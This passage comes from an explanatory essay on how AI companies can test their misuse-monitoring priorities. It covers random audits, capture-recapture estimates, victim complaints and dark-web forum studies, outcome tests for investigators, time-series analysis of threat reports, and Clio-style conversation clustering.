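In the hospital invoice example, the company found 40 hospital schemes and 5 rental schemes. Hospital fraud may have been more common all along. Or the two may have been equally common, and the company was watching hospitals more closely. Or the January report may have given fraudsters the idea, so that hospital fraud became more common only after the company had made it a priority. All three explanations fit these counts, so the company needs evidence that distinguishes them.

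| Evidence | Hospital fraud was always more common | Closer monitoring made it look more common | The report spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of accounts in July | More hospital fraud | About equal | More hospital fraud |
| Complaints from victims | More from hospitals | About equal | More from hospitals, but only after January |
| Schemes found per investigator | Higher for hospitals | Equal or lower for hospitals | Higher for hospitals |
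| Growth compared with a similar fraud nobody publicised | The same | The same | Faster |

A random sample in July can show whether hospital fraud has become more common, but not whether the report caused the increase. More than one explanation can be partly true.

### Random audits

A company can pick accounts at random and review each with equal care, whether or not a classifier has flagged it. Its priorities then have no influence on which accounts it sees. If 1% of accounts commit some kind of fraud, a sample of 10,000 should contain about 100 of them, and the number would rarely fall below 80 or rise above 120 by chance. This is accurate enough to show whether one common type of fraud occurs twice as often as another.

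The existing priorities can still bias the results through the reviewers. A reviewer who has spent six months on hospital invoices may spot a fake one at once but overlook a fake rental listing. The company could check for this by slipping known fakes of both kinds into the sample.

Random audits work much less well for rare harms. If reviewers check 10,000 random accounts and find nobody trying to make a biological weapon, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 accounts per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of finding none is (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a company with 100 million accounts, that would mean 30,000 accounts. Hardly anyone thinks the real number is that high, so the company would have learned almost nothing. To lower the limit to one per million, it would have to review about 3 million accounts and find none.

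The US tax authority has a similar problem, because it wants to audit people who probably owe money but also needs an accurate estimate of how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which used the agency's audit records, found that combining random and focused audits could raise revenue more efficiently while keeping the estimate accurate.

An AI company could do something similar by reviewing suspicious accounts at a higher rate and correcting for that afterwards. Suppose 10,000 of its million accounts look slightly suspicious. Reviewers check 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the rest, and find 50 cases, all among the suspicious accounts. The best estimate is 100 cases in total, but 5,000 checks are too few to rule out up to about 590 more among the accounts that looked innocent.

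Research on criminal forums shows that a targeted search can mislead badly. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a keyword search to collect 97,895 AI-related forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They then used a language model to pick out discussions of "vibe coding", in which people have AI write software from plain-language requests, and it selected 2,603 threads. They also read 600 threads from random samples, half of them spread across topics.

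The threads the model chose were longer and more detailed, but on their own they would have given "a wholly misleading characterisation" of the forums. The other samples included far more common uses of AI that were missing from the model's selection. Hughes and colleagues found that most practical use was in get-rich-quick schemes, spam websites and low-level fraud. A company whose classifiers look mainly for malware could be making the same mistake.

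### Estimating the cases nobody found

A company that detects misuse in two independent ways can estimate how much it has missed. Suppose a classifier finds 60 fraud schemes in a month, outside tips reveal 40, and 12 schemes are on both lists. The classifier caught 12 of the 40 schemes in the tips, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all schemes, there must be 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. The general formula is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

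where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of cases on both. Ecologists call the method capture and recapture, because they count animals by tagging some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) lists the standard assumptions. The population must not change during the count, investigators must be able to recognise the same case on both lists, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. AI misuse can violate all of these. If the company bans fraudsters as soon as its classifier finds them, they may be gone before anyone can send a tip, which could cut the overlap from 12 to 6 and double the estimate to 400. A reseller who returns under a new identity may look like two people, which also makes the estimate too high.

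Shared priorities cause the opposite error. If the classifier and the people sending tips both concentrate on the most conspicuous schemes, the overlap might rise to 24, and the estimated total would fall to 100. The two lists would contain 76 different schemes, so the company would think it had found 76% of the fraud when it had found only 38%.

Epidemiologists often face this problem. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) explains that the method underestimates the total when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other. Cancer registries, for example, compare death certificates with hospital records, and *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) notes that both are more likely to include severe cases. Adding a third or fourth list lets statisticians model some of these links, but they often can't verify the model. An AI company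 would do better to compare sources that are as different as possible, such as a classifier and banks' fraud records, than to compare two classifiers trained on the same cases.

The method also works worst for whatever the company has neglected, because small samples make the estimate unstable. If the two sources each find ten rental schemes and only one scheme appears in both, the estimate is 100. If two schemes appear in both, it drops to 50.

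### Evidence from outside the company

Victims' reports are a good check on an AI company's priorities because they don't depend on its monitoring, but victims often can't tell whether the criminal used AI. The FBI's annual report on online crime first counted AI-related complaints in its 2025 edition. It recorded more than 22,000, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, about 7%, and the FBI said its AI figures could be too low.

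Publicity may affect these figures too, since someone who has just read about cloned voices is more likely to suspect one. An AI company could avoid both problems by comparing its hospital and rental cases with all complaints about fake invoices and fake rentals, whether or not the victim mentioned AI. If hospitals filed no more complaints than tenants, the company would have reason to doubt its count of 40 to 5, unless defrauded hospitals were much less likely than defrauded tenants to complain.

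Companies that investigate break-ins provide a similar check on hacking figures, but victims notice some attacks much sooner than others. Kutscher describes criminal groups that aimed for immediate impact in 2025 and espionage groups that tried to stay hidden as long as possible. Investigators' records should therefore show a rise in extortion fairly quickly, while a rise in spying might take a year or more to appear.

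Leaked and seized files, such as those from al-Qaeda and the Social Design Agency, are another check, but they are rare, and the people who wrote them often had reason to impress someone.

Criminal forums provide far more material. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied about 373,000 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on the dark-web forum Dread. Monthly mentions of AI rose from an average of 1.4 before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 afterwards. Part of that rise may reflect busier communities, because these figures aren't adjusted for total posting, which varied between about 250 and 7,500 items a month. AI came up in only 0.3% of all the posts and comments.

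Dread's hacking community, where people discuss malware and other tools, produced 62% of the mentions of AI. The community for attacking banks had three mentions in about 6,500 posts and comments. It would have had about 67 at the hacking community's rate, so its small size doesn't explain the difference. This fits the finding from Anthropic's 832 banned accounts that hackers mostly used AI to prepare for attacks. Anthropic's classifiers didn't influence what people wrote on Dread, so the agreement is useful, but it isn't conclusive because someone can use AI to write to a bank without mentioning it on a forum.

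Hughes and colleagues concluded more broadly that, up to mid-2026, there was no evidence of AI causing major structural disruption on the hacking side of cybercrime. They extended their data to July 2026 and found that forum users had adopted Claude for coding in large numbers from January, but mostly for ordinary programming. Users also discussed AI agents, largely for dull administrative work and running bots.

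This need not contradict Anthropic's report that autonomous hacking had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, where spies and successful criminal gangs have little reason to explain their methods. They argue that if the tools were making a big difference, people would have started selling guides and services based on them. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, who have always bought such things on forums, but weak for government hackers. The forum evidence therefore casts some doubt on claims that AI has transformed everyday cybercrime, but it provides little evidence about the most dangerous attackers.

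### What would the next investigator find?

Economists studying racial bias developed a test for whether searchers are looking in the right places. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) examined police searches of cars in Maryland, where officers searched Black drivers more often than white drivers. They reasoned that officers who cared only about finding drugs would concentrate on whichever group carried them more often. Drivers in that group would respond by carrying drugs less often, until searches of both groups found drugs equally often. A lower success rate for searches of Black drivers would therefore have suggested prejudice.

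The rates of guilt were equal, according to the summary in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Dharmapala and Ross, 2003). Knowles and colleagues concluded that the gap in searches was consistent with no racial prejudice.

An AI company can calculate the same kind of rate by dividing its finds by the hours it spent looking. In the earlier example, where two harms are equally common and monitoring is split 70:30, both harms produce the same number of finds per hour, so the rate would give a manager no reason to favour A.

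But an average can mislead about what to do next. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police search blue drivers who are at least 25% likely to be guilty, but search red drivers only if they are at least 30% likely to be guilty. The lower threshold discriminates against blue drivers. However, many of the blue drivers they search are very likely to be guilty, so searches of blue drivers succeed more often on average. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that police were discriminating against red drivers.

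The same thing can happen with investigators. Suppose five people investigate hospital fraud. The first finds 20 schemes, the second 10 more, and the others 5, 3 and 2, an average of 8 each. One person investigates rental fraud and finds 5. A manager going by the averages would assign the next recruit to hospital fraud. But a sixth hospital investigator might find only one more scheme, while a second rental investigator might find four.

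The company can measure this directly by moving one investigator to rental fraud in randomly chosen months and counting what each team gains or loses. It also has to weigh the harm each scheme does, because one fake hospital invoice may cost more than 20 fake rentals combined. And a low rate of finds may mean monitoring is scaring fraudsters away, as in the warning paradox. In that case, the company would learn of its mistake only when hospital fraud went back up, some time after the investigators had moved.

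### Did the report change what attackers did?

Researchers could test whether a report spread a method by comparing the method's use before and after publication. As a control, they would also need to track a similar method that the company knew about but had not publicised.

Suppose 20 accounts a month use the publicised method before the report and 50 afterwards, while use of the other method rises from 10 to 20. If use of both methods would have doubled without the report, the report added 10 accounts. If both would have gained the same number of accounts, 10, it added 20. Researchers should therefore choose between these assumptions before they see the results, preferably by checking which one fitted earlier months.

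Several things could bias the comparison. Companies tend to publicise whatever is new and growing, so the publicised method might have grown faster anyway. A new model may come out in the same month and make one method easier than the other. News coverage may reach attackers who never read the report, and it may focus much more on one method than the other. Most companies improve their classifiers after an investigation, which raises the count for the publicised method even if nobody copies it. Researchers could avoid this by running the same classifier over records from both periods, if the company still has them.

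The report can also increase use of the control method. If defenders start blocking the publicised method and attackers switch to the control, the comparison will understate the report's influence.

A company with many methods to report could get better evidence by choosing the publication dates at random. It might describe half the methods in March and the other half in June, then see which ones spread between those months. It could privately warn the defenders who most needed to know before then. Some people would still be unprotected for three months, so this makes sense only for methods that do limited harm.

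Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for an AI threat report. The closest studies look at the release of AI models. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it:

*Y*ₜ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D*ₜ + *b*₃*P*ₜ + *e*ₜ

*Y*ₜ is the number of reports in week *t*, and *D*ₜ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. *P*ₜ counts the weeks since the event, and *e*ₜ is random variation. *b*₂ is the sudden jump, and *b*₃ is the change in the trend.

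They applied this to reports of malicious internet addresses, with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the event. Reports jumped by an estimated 1.12 million a week, about a quarter of the level just before the release. Reports of cryptocurrency scams also jumped, by about 720 a week.

ChatGPT seems unlikely to have caused so large a jump so quickly. Talk of getting around chatbots' safety rules took a few months to pick up on the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, and nobody in Dread's banking community mentioned AI until May 2024. Many organisations connect their security software directly to the database of malicious addresses, so the jump could have come from a few large new contributors. Luu and Samuel wrote that a control series could help rule out other explanations, but they did not use one.

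Researchers can also test the method on dates when nothing should have happened. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) looked for changes in 175 features of headlines. Several changed significantly after the release of early models, including Gopher, which apparently never had a public website that journalists could have used. With 175 features and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about nine significant results. Anyone studying threat reports should run the same analysis on months without a report, and distrust the method if it finds jumps in those months too.

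It also matters whether researchers measure what attackers do or what they talk about. Hughes and colleagues found waves of excitement about "Dark AI", chatbots advertised as free of safety rules. The press and security companies had heavily publicized these products. Forum users asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used the chatbots successfully. The apparent developers of one chatbot withdrew it and complained about the media, saying it was only an unrestricted version of ChatGPT.

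The publicity had probably led people to talk about Dark AI rather than use it, but a study that counted forum posts would have concluded that the publicity had made it popular among criminals.

### Looking without a list of threats

All of these tests compare threats that somebody has already thought of. To find others, a company needs to search its data without deciding in advance what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built partly for this purpose.

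Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation without private details. It then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title and arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, it put 94% into the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could do this regularly.

Clio has found misuse that nobody would have noticed in a single conversation. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but when investigators looked at the accounts, they found a coordinated spam network and removed it.

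Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the ratings with how often the classifiers had flagged each group of conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. A company that counted flags would have overestimated violence and underestimated explicit translations.

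Clio still depends on somebody's idea of what is worrying. Claude supplied the concern ratings, so any harm that both Claude and the classifiers failed to recognise would have stayed hidden. Before the 2024 US elections, analysts first selected conversations about American politics, so they had already decided where to look. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio can't prove a kind of misuse is absent, and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

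Outsiders could use a system like Clio to check a company's priorities. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). None of the projects set out to measure misuse, but some results included categories of misuse, which Anthropic passed to its safety staff. The researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

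Broad review intrudes on privacy more than targeted monitoring does. If one account in 1,000 is committing fraud, reviewers who sample 10,000 accounts at random will read the conversations of about 9,990 people who have done nothing wrong. Reading summaries instead reduces this intrusion but doesn't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that summaries from a local copy of Clio could leak private details in up to 65% of artificial medical chats.

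Safety work can be more intrusive still. When Anthropic used Clio to look for misuse, it switched off some of the privacy protections and let a small number of staff trace results to individual accounts, because it couldn't ban anyone otherwise. A company that only wants to check whether its priorities are right doesn't need to identify accounts, so it could keep the protections on and investigate separately if something serious turned up.

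### Threats too rare to count

None of these methods can count attacks that have never happened, so companies have to base some priorities on what an attacker could do and how much harm it would cause. A lack of past cases doesn't make such a priority self-confirming, but the company should still look for ways to find out whether the priority is wrong.

One way is to have testers open accounts, behave like people seeking a biological weapon, and measure how many of them the company catches. If it catches 90% of the testers and finds no real cases among all its users, it has probably missed at most one, because the chance of missing two would be only 1%. If it catches 20%, it could easily be missing a dozen. This gives much stronger evidence than a random audit because the classifiers check every account. But it works only if the testers behave like real attackers, and the scientists in Anthropic's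 biological cases mostly made requests that looked like ordinary research.

A company can also split its reasoning into steps and test some of them. For an AI-assisted biological attack to succeed, somebody has to want to carry it out, AI has to help with something that would otherwise have stopped them, and the rest of the plan has to work. Hong and colleagues' trial tested the second step with novices in a laboratory, using models from 2025. Nobody can run an experiment on the first step, but police and intelligence agencies have some evidence about how many people try.

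A rough estimate of the probability of an attack may be enough to make a decision. Suppose that monitoring costs $10 million a year and would halve the risk of an attack that kills a million people. If the company values each life at $10 million, monitoring is worthwhile as long as the annual risk is above one in 500,000. People who put the risk at one in 1,000 can support it, and so can people who put it at one in 100,000. If a stricter safeguard costs $1 billion a year in delayed research and reduces the risk by the same amount, the risk has to be above one in 5,000, so only the first group would support it.

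The assumption that monitoring halves the risk matters just as much, and it is easier to test. If planted cases show that the company catches few attackers, or if the attackers it blocks can get the same help from a competitor, the true reduction may be closer to 5%. The annual risk would then have to be above one in 50,000 to justify the monitoring.

Finally, a company can say in advance what results would lead it to lower a priority. Before anyone repeats Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, the company could announce how small the benefit from AI would have to be for it to relax its safeguards against novices, and how large the trial would have to be for the result to count. If the company can't name any result that would lower the priority, it is unlikely to learn from more tests whether the priority is right.
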